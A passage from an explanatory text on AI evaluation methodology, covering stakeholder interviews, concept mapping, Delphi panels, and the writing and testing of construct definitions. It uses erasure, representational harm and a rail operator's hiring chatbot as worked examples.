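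The participants did not talk to the chatbot, write the rules or have to agree with one another, and Bergman and colleagues describe STELA's process as neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory. They also commissioned a review of the rules against legal and human rights standards, which revealed some tensions with what participants wanted, but they left the review's advice out of the published rules. In *Chain of Alignment*, by contrast, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) use the public's wishes to set the objectives and expert knowledge to shape the rules that serve them. How to elicit concerns is a separate question from who should have the final say. STELA also does not establish that a chatbot following the community's rules would do less harm, a question Bergman and colleagues leave to future research.

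### Concept elicitation interviews

STELA had a fixed number of sessions, so the researchers could not tell whether a ninth session would have produced new rules. Medical researchers have a procedure for deciding when to stop, which they use when developing patient-reported outcome measures (questionnaires that patients complete about their own symptoms and daily lives). The US Food and Drug Administration recommends starting with interviews to find the concepts that matter most to patients, according to *Development and content validity of the Lupus Foundation of America rapid evaluation*. Researchers test a draft questionnaire on patients only later.

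The interviewer works from a guide but asks open questions. In *Development and content validation of a symptom assessment for eosinophilic gastritis*, interviews with 28 patients lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. Researchers transcribe the recordings and label each passage with the concept it expresses, such as "pain after eating". *Beyond diagnostic test performance*, a study of satisfaction with medical tests, used separate guides for patients and clinicians and recorded whether each concept came up spontaneously or only when the interviewer probed for it. AI evaluators could easily record this too. If screeners mention over-reliance only after the interviewer does, the concern may come more from the evaluators than from the screeners.

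Interviewing stops at saturation, the point at which no new relevant concept emerges. To check for it, researchers put the interviews in date order, split them into groups and count the new concepts in each group. *Content validation of a self-report daily diary*, a study of sickle cell disease, used groups of three interviews. Suppose the library from the earlier example checks its user interviews in the same way. The first three people raise nine concepts, the next three add four, the next three add one, and the last three add none. The library could stop after these 12 interviews, with 14 concepts.

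Some researchers use saturation to decide when to stop recruiting, as the gastritis team did. Others check for it after recruitment ends, which is weaker because it may then be too late to interview anyone else. The point at which researchers reach saturation depends on how finely they divide the concepts. If they label every complaint about waiting as "speed", they will reach it sooner than if they separate waiting for an answer from waiting for a book.

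Most importantly, saturation applies only to the kind of people interviewed. If all 12 of the library's interviewees were students, evaluators could still miss the concerns of the man with the housing form, even if the last group raised no new concepts. Evaluators should therefore check for saturation in each stakeholder group separately, which soon multiplies the number of interviews.

Researchers already use ordinary interviews for AI. *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* reports interviews with about 20 clinicians, about 20 developers and others on health tools that infer a person's state from sensor data. The study identified five criteria for trusting the results, including that they agree with the patient's own experience and that they support human expertise rather than replace it. The team behind Samiksha, a community-based AI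 evaluation, interviewed civil society organisations. The formal saturation check seems to be used mainly in health and social research. Holmes and colleagues recommend interviews but give no rule for when to stop.

### From many statements to a few constructs

A dozen interviews or a workshop can easily produce a hundred statements, too many to measure separately, so someone has to group them. If the evaluators do this alone, their own view of the subject will determine the constructs. In concept mapping, the participants group the statements and a program combines their groupings. The method dates from the 1980s, and *Introduction to a special issue on concept mapping* (Trochim and McLinden, 2017) describes it as a way for a group to set out a shared framework on any topic.

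Participants begin by completing a prompt as many times as they can, such as "This screening tool would be a success if ...". A researcher removes duplicates and splits statements that contain two ideas. *Digital transformation and middle managers' leadership skills and behavior* gives 80 to 100 statements as the ideal. An invented example with only six, from the rail operator's hiring tool, is enough to follow the arithmetic:

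- A: I can see why it put someone at the top.
- B: I can tell an applicant why she wasn't shortlisted.
- C: Checking it takes less time than reading the form.
- D: We finish the shortlist before the deadline.
- E: People who are good in a disruption don't end up at the bottom.
- F: A career break doesn't push anyone down the list.

Ten people, seven screeners and three former applicants, each sort the statements into piles by meaning and name each pile. They follow the rules in *Identifying what matters to adults with mobility limitations*, a study of patients' experiences with medication. Each statement goes into only one pile, there must be at least two piles with at least two statements in each, and nobody may sort by importance. Four people make the piles AB, CD and EF. Three make ACD and BEF, separating what affects staff from what affects applicants. Two make CD and ABEF, separating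 speed from everything else. One makes ABF and CDE, separating what the operator owes applicants from what it gains from the tool.

The program builds a co-occurrence matrix, which records how many people put each pair of statements in the same pile. A and B were together in seven of the sorts above (4 + 2 + 1).

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
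| C | | | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| D | | | | 1 | 0 |
| E | | | | | 9 |

The program then uses multidimensional scaling to place the statements on a flat map, with high-count pairs close together and low-count pairs far apart. In the commonly used non-metric version, only the order of the distances has to match the order of the counts. One layout that works puts C and D at (0, 0), A at (6, −3.5), B at (9.3, −1.5), E at (8, 3.7) and F at (9, 3). C and D, which everyone put together, share a point. E and F are 1.2 apart, A and B are 3.9 apart, and B and C, which nobody put together, are 9.4 apart.

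A number called stress measures how badly the map fits:

stress = √( Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd² )

Here d is the distance between two statements on the map, d̂ is the nearest value that would keep all the distances in the right order, and the sums run over all the pairs. With six statements, the distances can be in exactly the right order, so the stress is zero. Real studies have far more pairs to fit into two dimensions. *Learning Objectives for a Telemedicine Curriculum in Medical Education* reports an average stress of 0.28 over 69 concept mapping studies and 0.242 for its own map.

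Researchers often divide the map into clusters using Ward's method, as in *Using concept mapping to identify policy options and interventions*. Every statement starts as its own cluster. At each step, the program combines the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total spread, which is the sum of squared distances from the statements to the centre of their cluster. Merging C with D adds nothing, E with F adds 0.7, and A with B adds 7.4. The next merger, of AB with EF, would add 34.9. This jump is a good reason to stop at three clusters. The team might name them "explanations" (AB), "time saved" (CD) and "finding the right people" (EF), using the names on the sorters' piles.

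**Rating.** Each participant also rates every statement's importance from 1 to 5, and the program averages the ratings by statement and by cluster. Suppose the "time saved" cluster scores 4.5, "finding the right people" 3.9 and "explanations" 3.65. The "explanations" cluster includes statement B, which averages 3.4 overall, but 2.9 among the seven screeners and 4.7 among the three applicants. If the operator dropped the lowest-rated cluster, it would drop a statement that the applicants consider very important.

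The example also shows that the map can lose distinctions people made when sorting. Three of the ten people separated effects on staff from effects on applicants, which is a good way to think about a hiring tool, but no cluster reflects this. The only trace is that B lies almost as close to F as to A. Evaluators should look through the original piles for a minority that sorted on a different principle, and check whether clustering the full matrix gives the same groups as clustering the map.

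Researchers have to choose how many clusters to keep, since the program does not set the number. *Group concept mapping to develop a salon-based HPV self-collection intervention* describes this choice as subjective. Two researchers started from an upper limit and reviewed each merger as the number of clusters fell. Researchers may also need to correct the clusters themselves. In the study of older people's mental health services, nine items did not seem to belong in the clusters the program had assigned them to.

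Sorting is also tedious, and people drop out or misunderstand it. *Head and neck cancer treatment outcome priorities* cites a recommendation of 20 to 30 sorters. The telemedicine study began with 24, but 13 sorted only some of the statements and one misunderstood the instructions, which left ten. In *How would you like to be helped?*, a study of employment support for people with mental health problems, 28 of 63 participants finished sorting. One person in the cancer study sorted the outcomes by personal importance, and the researchers had to discard the result. A small organisation may realistically get ten careful sorters, but it should treat the map as a basis for discussion.

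Health researchers have used concept mapping to turn people's statements into a measuring instrument. *Development of a Quality Management Model and Self-assessment Questionnaire*, for example, used it to produce a questionnaire on care that combines online and in-person visits. Nobody appears to have published a concept mapping study of criteria for evaluating an AI system. The closest work is *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026), in which 12 people arranged statements about Danish policy evaluation or government use of AI directly on a flat surface. The researchers then compared these arrangements with a language model's numerical representations of the same text. Some participants found it hard to fit all the relationships into two dimensions. The Danish session took half a day, which suggests that organisations could manage a similar exercise for evaluation criteria.

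### The Delphi method

Concept mapping groups the statements, whereas the Delphi method asks people to agree on which ones to keep. A panel rates a list of statements, usually in an anonymous online questionnaire, sees a summary of how the others responded, and rates them again. Schifano and Niederberger call a study a Delphi only if it has several people with relevant knowledge, at least two rounds, and feedback between the rounds. They accept personal experience as relevant knowledge, so patients and rejected applicants qualify.

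Researchers may begin by asking the panel open questions and writing the statements from the answers. More often, they draft the statements themselves and let the panel comment. Of the 287 studies in the review, 54 per cent had three rounds and 36 per cent had two. Half the panels had 31 or fewer members in the first round, and five-point scales were the most common.

A consensus threshold determines which statements the panel keeps. Most studies use the percentage of the panel who agree, with cut-offs of 70 per cent (87 studies), 80 per cent (67) or 75 per cent (49). In *A study protocol for international consensus guidelines on music therapy*, the panel keeps a statement if at least 80 per cent rate it 4 or 5 out of 5, rates it again if the figure is between 60 and 79 per cent, and discards it if the figure is lower. This continues for up to five rounds. Under this rule, a panel of 25 would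 keep a criterion with 20 supporters, rate one with 16 again, and discard one with 12.

Researchers should set the consensus threshold in advance so that they can't choose whichever one gives the result they want. Only 36 per cent of the studies reported doing so. The scale also matters. In one experiment that Schifano and Niederberger describe, a nine-point scale produced the most consensus and a five-point scale the least. The cut-off was 75 per cent for each, but the definition of agreement covered a different number of points.

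Participants in a Delphi can reach high agreement without persuading one another. Experts tire, and some give in to the majority to finish the process. Panels that did not grow shrank by an average of 19 per cent between the first and last rounds, and if those who leave hold minority views, consensus rises without anyone changing their mind. Inviting everyone to every round, including those who missed one, helps, and in one experiment it raised the response rate from 46 to 61 per cent.

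At least one study of AI behaviour, *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), has used Delphi panels. After two rounds, the experts had reached consensus on 29 of 48 statements about education. They agreed on all seven about how learning works but on none of the four about emotions. For a third round, the researchers added concrete examples, which brought two more statements to consensus, but 87.8 per cent of individual ratings stayed the same. The remaining 17 disagreements look like real differences of opinion. An evaluator who scored a language model only on the agreed statements would leave out the emotional side of education.

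Cornelisse and colleagues' work on the health rubric resembled a Delphi study, with three rounds of comments by email and a survey in the last round. They had decided beforehand to go ahead once nobody raised a substantive objection. This standard is easier to meet than 80 per cent agreement, because a panellist who has no time to read the draft counts the same as one who approves of it.

Researchers have also tried replacing the panel with language models. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* reports a rerun of an earlier Delphi on the future of AI in pathology, using three models at several settings. Every combination of model and settings reached consensus on a larger share of the 180 questions than the human experts had. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* describes earlier experiments in which panels that included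 language models also agreed faster. These experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may imitate a panel more convincingly. Even so, an evaluator who wants to know where stakeholders disagree has little use for a substitute that agrees more readily than they do. A simulated panel could still be worth running to find ambiguous statements before asking busy people to rate them.

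## Writing an explicit definition of the construct

In the rail example, staff and former applicants produced three clusters of statements, and the team named one "explanations". That name is still only a background concept, so the team needs a written definition before it can score the replies of the hiring tool's chatbot.

If the team writes that "the tool explains its rankings", each scorer has to decide alone whether "her overall fit was lower" is an explanation. Agarwal and colleagues call this problem under-specification. The team might then go to the other extreme and count any reply that contains the word "because". Scorers would agree perfectly, and a program could do the scoring, but they would wrongly pass "She missed the shortlist because her score was lower" and wrongly fail "She missed the shortlist: the advertisement requires control-room work and her form shows none". A definition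 that admits the wrong cases or excludes the right ones in this way is over-specified. High agreement between scorers is therefore weak evidence that their definition is good.

Agarwal and colleagues set three criteria for a definition. Its terms must be clear enough for different teams to read them the same way (clarity). It must connect the concept to things an observer could find in an output (operationalisability). It must separate the cases that people will want to tell apart in the results (granularity). Their worksheet for judging definitions gives the top mark for granularity only to those that state what they include and exclude.

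### Coherence and differentiation

Political scientists faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. *What Makes a Concept Good?* (Gerring, 1999) describes a concept as a fit between a word, a list of attributes and the things that have those attributes. It lists eight criteria for a good concept: familiarity, resonance (whether the word is memorable), parsimony, coherence, differentiation, depth (how much else the instances have in common), usefulness to a theory, and usefulness alongside related concepts. Coherence and differentiation are the most useful criteria for writing a test.

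A concept is coherent if its attributes belong together. Gerring's example of an incoherent concept is "ideology", for which he found at least 35 possible attributes in the literature. Some scholars define it as a system of ideas that promotes social change, and others as one that prevents it. Attributes can also be compatible but unrelated, as in a category of curly-haired heads of state. The usual remedy is to find a core principle that explains the other attributes, as "rule by the people" does for democracy.

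Differentiation is how clearly a concept is distinguished from similar concepts. A definition of "car" need not mention that cars are greasy, because trucks and bicycles are greasy too. But a definition can distinguish a concept well and still miss its meaning. Defining humans as featherless two-legged animals picks out one species but leaves out nearly everything people mean by "human". A definition can also be too narrow, as when defining a mother as the person who gives birth to a child excludes adoptive and foster mothers.

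Both criteria apply to the rail team's "explanations". The cluster contains two statements, one about a screener seeing why somebody came top and one about telling an applicant why she wasn't shortlisted. Three of the ten sorters put these in separate piles, so it isn't obvious that they cohere. Their common core may be that the reader can connect an applicant's position in the ranking to something in her application. The most similar constructs are accuracy (whether the ranking was right) and faithfulness (whether the reason given is the one that produced the ranking). If the definition doesn't exclude them, some scorers will mark down a clear explanation because they disagree with the decision.

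Gerring argues that the criteria for a good definition conflict with one another. He needs six attributes to distinguish ideology from all its near-synonyms, which makes the definition hard to remember. Dropping the attributes that don't fit a core makes the definition coherent but less familiar. He therefore expects a range of acceptable definitions and no single best one, so someone has to choose among them.

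### The definition of erasure

Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues took a definition of erasure to workshops with members of the public, and their criteria included coherence and differentiation (*Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, 2026). The definition, one of the most fully worked-out in AI evaluation, comes from *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025).

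Researchers use "representational harm" for cases where a system depicts some social groups less favourably than others or fails to recognise them. They usually divide it into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. An earlier definition described erasure as a failure to recognise that a group exists, but did not specify what this looks like in text. This is a serious gap because the evidence of erasure is often something missing from the text. Researchers also used "harm" sometimes for what a system does and sometimes for its effect on people.

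Corvi and colleagues separate the two with speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed to describe how people do things by speaking. In the question "Can you pass the salt?", the *locutionary act* is the words in their order. The *illocutionary act* is what the speaker does with them, in this case making a request. The *perlocutionary effects* are what happens as a result, such as somebody passing the salt, or passing the pepper instead. The speaker could make the same request in many other ways, such as "This food needs salt!", so a list of phrases will never capture it.

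In a test of a language model, the illocutionary act is the system's behaviour and the perlocutionary effects are the system's impact. Some versions of the theory define an illocutionary act by the speaker's intention. Corvi and colleagues don't want to attribute intentions to a language model, so they rely on what a human reader would take the text to be doing.

They then define representational harm as the effect a text has when it further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, an ordering of groups that gives some of them more power, status or opportunity. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are kinds of behaviour that have this effect. An erasing act "invokes within-hierarchy similarity to disempower one or more social groups", meaning that it treats people as more alike than they are, in a way that leaves some of them with less power.

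Three invented remarks about old people show how the three behaviours differ. "Old people can't use computers" is a stereotype because it treats old people as alike, as different from everyone else, and as having a trait that marks them as members of the group. "Old people are a nuisance" demeans them by presenting them as worse than other people. "Old people don't need large print, they read the same books as the rest of us" erases a difference that matters. Corvi and colleagues distinguish all three behaviours using the same two questions, about similarity and about who counts as an authentic member, which makes the set coherent.

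Separating behaviour from effects also shows what a test of outputs cannot measure. An earlier list of representational harms included people's reduced ability to take part in public debate. Corvi and colleagues classify this as an effect and expect that measuring it would require studying people's behaviour over time.

### Twelve patterns

A scorer still needs to know what to look for, so Corvi and colleagues divide erasure into twelve patterns. The patterns fall into two families, which Nguyen and colleagues call equalising and homogenising. Equalising speech presents groups' needs, experiences or responsibilities as equal when they aren't. Homogenising speech presents the groups or their members as indistinguishable.

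| What the speech does | Equalising | Homogenising |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a claim | Questions needs that differ from the majority's, or gives them low priority | Treats different groups or individuals as the same |
| Makes a claim | Denies or plays down a group's suffering | Denies that a group exists, or fails to recognise it |
| Makes a claim | Spreads the blame for a harm, for example to its victims | Denies that a group has members with a certain characteristic |
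| Urges others to act | Calls for the same treatment for everyone | Calls for a group's exclusion |
| Threatens or promises | Threatens or promises the same treatment | Threatens or promises exclusion |
| Lays down a rule | Refuses accommodations | Refuses access |

The rows follow the philosopher John Searle's classification of speech acts. Corvi and colleagues used it to look for patterns that their reading in linguistics and social science might have missed. Searle's remaining class, expressions of feeling, has no row because a speaker can turn any of the patterns into an expression of feeling by adding approval ("It's good that ...").

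"There aren't many wheelchair users here, so we needn't think about a ramp" fits the equalising pattern about needs. "Aren't deaf and hard-of-hearing people basically the same?" fits the homogenising pattern of treating groups as the same. "Dyslexic students shouldn't get extra time just because they're dyslexic" counts as equalising because it is a call for the same treatment.

Many people would dispute that last example. A teacher who believes a fair exam gives everyone the same time limit might call the remark an opinion about fairness, and few people would call it "erasure" in conversation. Corvi and colleagues have given up some of what Gerring calls familiarity in exchange for coherence, but the teacher can at least find the row of the table she objects to.

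Corvi and colleagues re-examined FairPrism, a dataset of 5,000 prompts and AI replies that people had labelled for stereotyping and demeaning, to show how looser definitions affect scorers. FairPrism's definition of stereotyping covers individuals whom a reader might assume to belong to a group, so "Sally is terrible at math" counts as somewhat stereotyping. Corvi and colleagues object that nothing in the sentence shows that Sally is a woman, or even human, and that it may be true of her. They would record it as a remark about an individual. Labellers also disagreed about "Keep your daughters locked up!", which is an order, while FairPrism's definitions deal mainly with descriptions. The newer taxonomy classes it as demeaning because it calls for treating people like children or animals.

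These diagnoses are plausible, but Corvi and colleagues only predict that labellers would agree more often if they used the taxonomy. They did not test this by having people label text with it.

Evaluators need more than the twelve patterns before they can start labelling. They must decide who or what will apply the guidelines, and whether to record only that a text contains erasure or also which pattern it follows. They must choose which hierarchies and groups to include, such as gender and disability but perhaps not rivalries between universities. They must also define the terms used in the patterns, for example by stating whether a translated form counts as an "accommodation".

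### An alternative with the blanks left open

Corvi and colleagues limited their definition to single pieces of text about social groups. That definition could miss a travel assistant that never recommends anything in a certain part of a city, since each reply might be unobjectionable on its own. It also leaves out the loss of languages, topics and histories, which people call "erasure" too. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) therefore worked out what any definition of erasure has to state, and left evaluators to fill in the details for their own setting.

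Their example is a program that summarises news articles. It writes of a man that "He then died in an officer-involved shooting." An evaluator who suspects erasure has to specify six things:

- the target, or what the text may erase, which is the officers' role in the death;
- the object of analysis, or where to look for it, which is the summary;
- the background conditions, or the pattern that the text should not repeat, which is the news media's habit of playing down police use of deadly force;
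- the base knowledge, or what the text ought to reflect, which is the original article;
- the alternative, a better text that reflects the same knowledge, such as "police officers shot and killed him";
- the de-emphasis, or how the text falls short of the alternative, which is that its wording hides who fired.

The base knowledge keeps scorers from unfairly blaming the program for erasing who fired if the article never mentioned it. The summary comes closest to the pattern about spreading blame in Corvi and colleagues' taxonomy, but it names no social group, so scorers could easily disagree about whether it belongs there.

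Liu and colleagues used the six components to examine nine earlier papers on erasure in language technology. One paper measured "geographic erasure" by having a model complete phrases such as "I am from" and comparing each country's probability with its share of the world's English speakers. The formula is precise, but the construct it measures is under-specified. Liu and colleagues could not tell which background conditions the measure was based on, and they ask why the probabilities should match the distribution of English speakers and not, for instance, that of the model's users. It is also unclear whether a low figure means that the model erases a country or the English speakers in it.

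The papers they reviewed rarely described a better alternative. Describing one is worthwhile for other constructs too. If the rail team can't write the reply a screener would have wanted, it probably doesn't yet know what it means by an explanation. An evaluator who wants a list to score with right away will still find Corvi and colleagues' taxonomy more useful, because Liu and colleagues leave all the choices to the evaluator.

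### The concept spec

Agarwal and colleagues turned the idea of patterns into a standard form for any construct, which they call a concept specification, or concept spec. The spec is a set of patterns, S = {P₁, P₂, ..., Pₙ}, which together should cover the ways the concept can appear in a system's outputs. Each pattern has four parts:

P = ⟨T, K, Z, Θ⟩

T is the template, a sentence with gaps called slots. K is the set of key terms with their definitions. Z is the set of slots, each with a list of permitted values and a definition for every value. Θ is the set of theories that justify including the pattern.

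For the rail operator's "explanations", one pattern might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Template | The reply connects an applicant's [POSITION] to a [REQUIREMENT] and gives [EVIDENCE]. |
| Key terms | *Requirement*: anything the job advertisement asks for. *Evidence*: something a reader could check against the application form. |
| Slot: POSITION | *Shortlisted*; *not shortlisted*. |
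| Slot: REQUIREMENT | *Qualification*: a certificate or licence. *Experience*: past work of a stated kind. *Skill*: an ability, such as managing disruption. *Availability*: hours or place of work. |
| Slot: EVIDENCE | *Present*: the reply names something on the form. *Absent*: the reply names something the form lacks. |
| Theory | Contrastive explanation, the view in philosophy that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. |

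The reply about control-room work now passes, although it doesn't contain "because". Its values are *not shortlisted*, *experience* and *absent*. "Her score was lower" fails because it doesn't name a requirement. "She lives too far away" also fails, unless the advertisement specifies where the controller must live. The operator can also use the filled slots to answer more detailed questions, such as whether the chatbot gives evidence less often for applicants who missed the shortlist.

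A full spec would need more patterns, such as one for replies that compare two applicants. It should also state that the definition does not cover faithfulness. This pattern would count a chatbot's reply as an explanation even if the reason it gave had nothing to do with how the ranking model scored the form. If the operator wants to give the chatbot's reasons to rejected applicants, it needs to define and test faithfulness separately.

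### Drafting a spec with a language model

The spec above took some thought, even though it has only one pattern. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could write the first draft of a spec. They built two versions, both with OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since superseded.

The direct version is a single request to the model for a spec of the concept. The request includes a short explanation of systematisation, the criteria from the worksheet and the form of a concept spec.

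In the multi-agent version, copies of the model divide the work as a careful team might. One copy searches the literature and writes a report. Others play a panel of experts, such as a human-rights lawyer, a sociolinguist and a content moderator, who propose ways the concept might appear. Another copy merges their proposals over several rounds, as in a Delphi study. Then one copy drafts the spec and another criticises it against the worksheet, and they repeat this until they have a final version. The process saves the literature report and a record of the simulated discussion, so people can trace where a pattern came from.

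Agarwal and colleagues tried both versions on hate-based rhetoric and on digital empathy (empathy as a chatbot expresses it). For comparison, they took an existing paper on each concept and converted its definitions into the same form by hand. They do not regard these reference specs as a gold standard, because the papers defined the concepts in prose and for other purposes.

Two specialists scored the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Each took one concept and spent about 15 hours rating its three specs. Both co-authored the paper but did not help produce the specs. They saw the specs in random order but could often have recognised the method from the style. They judged provenance (whether readers can trace decisions to real sources), completeness and salience (relevance to stakeholders' needs) from the records of the process, so the direct version has no scores on these three criteria.

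| | Hate: direct | Hate: multi-agent | Hate: reference | Empathy: direct | Empathy: multi-agent | Empathy: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Operationalisability | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Granularity | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Provenance | – | 3 | 4 | – | 2 | 5 |
| Completeness | – | 4 | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |
| Salience | – | 4 | 2 | – | 4 | 4 |

The AI drafts matched or beat the reference specifications on operationalisability and granularity for both concepts. The multi-agent version was no better overall than the single request, and much less clear on empathy. Its main advantage is that it leaves a record of the simulated discussion, but each record ran to more than a hundred pages, and the specialists could not check all of it.

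The most discouraging scores are for clarity, where three of the four AI drafts received the lowest mark. On the worksheet, that mark means a spec has several unresolved gaps, ambiguities or inconsistencies. A model's own check against a list of criteria evidently can't replace a reader, because the drafts scored this low even though the direct version had the worksheet's criteria in its instructions and the multi-agent version had a critic that scored every draft against them.

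The salience scores also need some caution. The worksheet calls for evidence of stakeholder involvement, but the multi-agent process scored 4 on both concepts even though no stakeholder took part. The specialists must have been judging how relevant the material looked to them. Agarwal and colleagues state that simulated experts cannot replace real ones or affected communities.

### Slots that don't match their values

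The specialists repeatedly found that a slot's definition in the AI drafts did not match its list of values. In the multi-agent spec for hate-based rhetoric, the protected characteristics that define a target group include language, but no value covers it. Migration status is among the values but not in the definition. A scorer who reads an attack on people for the language they speak will find that it fits the definition but has no matching value. If the evaluators then report how often a model attacks "protected groups", their figure will omit those cases without any indication.

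The rail spec would have the same fault if its list of requirements lacked *availability*. The reply "she can't work nights, and the advertisement asks for it" would still fit the definition of a requirement, but a scorer would have to leave the slot empty or mislabel the reply as *skill*.

Some values overlapped or had circular definitions. Non-binary people appeared under both "gender" and "gender identity", and the value for race and ethnicity was defined as "references to groups by race or ethnicity". The model made other definitions too specific. For emotional support in a chatbot's reply, the multi-agent spec gave a search pattern for "here for you", "listen" or "understand", which would match "I understand that your parcel is late" and miss "What a horrible week you've had".

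Agarwal and colleagues found mismatches between slots and values only in the AI drafts, which they attribute to the inconsistency of language models. A current model may make fewer of these mistakes than o3. Mismatches are also among the easier faults to catch, because a reader can compare each definition with its list without knowing much about the subject.

### Comparing two specs

Two specs can divide the same concept differently, and reading them side by side won't always show whether they capture the same distinctions. Agarwal and colleagues devised a measure for this called information recoverability. They had a newer model, GPT-5.4, label the same texts twice, once with each spec. They then trained a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, to predict the labels from one spec (the target) using only the labels from the other (the source). For each slot in the target,

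recoverability = 1 − CE / H

H is the entropy of the target's labels, which measures in bits how uncertain they are before anyone sees the source's labels. CE is the cross-entropy, the error, also in bits, when the model predicts the target's labels from the source's on texts it was not trained on. For example, if a value applies to exactly half the texts, its entropy is 1 bit, and a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits gives a recoverability of 0.4. A score of 1 means the source's labels completely determine the target's, and 0 means they don't help at all. The overall figure adds up the errors and the entropies across all the slots before dividing, so slots with more uncertain labels count for more.

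On 2,000 posts from the social network Gab, the multi-agent spec for hate-based rhetoric recovered the direct spec with a score of 0.505, compared with 0.391 in the other direction. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direct spec is coarser, because it is easier to recover a coarse category from a fine one than the reverse, as when working out a county from a town. Both scores are well below 1, so each spec also makes distinctions that the other lacks.

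The pattern reversed for digital empathy, measured on 764 samples from chatbot conversations. The direct spec recovered the multi-agent spec with a score of 0.317, while the multi-agent spec recovered the direct one with a score of 0.277. Scores involving the reference spec were lower, between 0.124 and 0.172, because it rates broad dimensions of empathy on a scale, while the AI drafts sort replies into categories.

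Recoverability measures overlap and is a poor guide to quality. It also doesn't closely match the specialists' ratings of detail. They gave both AI drafts for hate-based rhetoric a 3 for granularity, and for empathy they rated the multi-agent spec as more granular, although the recoverability scores suggest the opposite. Unreliable labels may explain part of this. When a second model relabelled the texts, its chance-corrected agreement with GPT-5.4 was 0.59 to 0.68 on the Gab posts but only 0.40 to 0.48 on the empathy conversations. Labels that vary at random are hard to predict, which would lower the empathy scores whatever the specs were like.

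Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether people or models label text better with one of these specs than with a short definition or none, though better labeling is the main reason to write one. They also did not have practitioners try the method to see whether it makes the work easier. The specialists' 15 hours covered three specs and two sets of records, so checking a single draft should take less time, but it still requires someone who knows the subject.

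## Testing the definition with stakeholders

A specialist who checks a concept spec can find a slot with a missing value or a term with two meanings, but will find it harder to tell whether the people a system affects would recognise the concept. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues took Corvi and colleagues' definition of erasure and its twelve patterns to members of the public before anyone built a test from it.

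The researchers held six two-hour workshops in New York City. They recruited through flyers, online advertisements and word of mouth, and required only that participants be adults with some experience of online media or AI. They invited all 57 people who completed a screening survey, and 23 came. Each received $75. In total, the workshops took 46 hours of participants' time and $1,725 in payments, not counting the facilitators' work or the analysis of the recordings.

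The researchers wanted evidence about the definition but did not give participants control over it. They used eight criteria, including four kinds of validity (face, content, substantive and consequential) and Gerring's coherence and differentiation. The other two, salience and legitimacy, came from research on environmental policy. Salience is how relevant the definition is to stakeholders, and legitimacy is whether it takes account of their different values and concerns.

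### The six activities

| Activity | What participants did | Evidence it was meant to yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experiences | Saw one to three examples of erasure, without the word itself, and wrote down similar ones from their own lives | Face, content and substantive validity; legitimacy; salience |
| 2. Own definitions | Heard the word "erasure" and proposed definitions | Face and content validity |
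| 3. Examples | Wrote down speech that they considered erasure | Face, content and substantive validity; coherence; differentiation; legitimacy; salience |
| 4. Labelling | Marked 40 short remarks as erasure, harmful in another way, or harmless | Content validity; coherence; differentiation; salience |
| 5. Critique | Read and annotated a one-page handout with the definition and its patterns | Face, content and substantive validity; coherence; differentiation; legitimacy; salience |
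| 6. Scenarios | Discussed longer stories about AI systems, who might be harmed, and what the system could do instead | Consequential validity; legitimacy; salience |

Participants did not see the definition until after the first three activities. If someone described an incident that fit one of the twelve patterns, that supported the definition's substantive validity. If the incident fit none of them, the researchers had to work out whether the definition had a gap or the person was using the word more loosely than a test could.

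Labelling tested differentiation because participants had to separate erasure from other harmful speech. The worksheet mixed blunt remarks with subtle ones, such as "Oh, you're from Pakistan? I loved my trip to India!" The scenarios were the main source of evidence on consequential validity, since a story about a travel assistant or a staff newsletter gave participants consequences to discuss.

The first activity produced the richest material. Labelling and critique were the most useful for testing substantive validity, coherence and differentiation. The third activity was less reliable because participants' examples ranged from a single phrase ("ladies and gentlemen") to a whole media practice, such as editing photographs to fit a story. The researchers found these examples hard to compare with a taxonomy of individual remarks.

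### Agreement with the core definition

Participants' definitions were close to the core of Corvi and colleagues' definition. They described erasure as something that happens to social groups and reinforces their disadvantage, and they distinguished it from speech that is only rude or inaccurate. Many of their examples also matched the patterns. One participant was told "you're a Chinese guy" after saying he was Taiwanese, which fits the pattern of failing to recognise a group. Another cited a study that blamed poverty on the choices of single Black mothers, which fits the pattern of spreading the blame for a harm.

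By the researchers' count, participants came up with examples of six of the twelve patterns. The other six were calls to treat everyone the same, threats or promises to do so, refusals of accommodations, and the three patterns about exclusion. Participants agreed that these were erasure too, but only after seeing them on the handout, so the evidence for them is weaker.

The count depends on how the researchers matched examples to patterns. One participant named arguments against affirmative action, which present help for some students as unfair to others. The researchers classified this as questioning a group's needs, but it looks at least as close to calling for the same treatment, which the handout illustrates with "Special accommodations for women or minorities are unfair to everyone else." Scorers will probably also have trouble with patterns that researchers can't easily tell apart.

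### Unclear boundaries

Participants disagreed with the taxonomy, or found it unclear, mostly where a remark's meaning depended on who it was about or who was speaking.

Participants often labelled two remarks about dominant groups as harmful but not erasure. One was "No one has held a white man back", and the other barred straight people from a place. Participants reasoned that the same words do different damage depending on the target's place in a social hierarchy. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an instrument could score severity, with higher scores for erasure of marginalised groups. But a low score would still count the remark about white men as mild erasure, and many participants did not consider it erasure at all. An evaluator who agrees with them needs to write a definition that excludes such remarks.

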